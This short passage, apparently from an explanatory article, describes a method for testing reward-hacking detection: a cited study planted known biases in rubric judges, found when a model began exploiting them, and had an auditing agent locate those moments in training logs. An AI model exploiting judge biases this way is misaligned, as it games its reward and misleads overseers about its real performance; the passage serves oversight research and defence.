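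Developers can test the procedure by planting an error. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases, which let them identify when a model began to exploit each one. They then had an auditing agent look for the same moment in the training logs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the agent flagged all six runs in which exploitation occurred.
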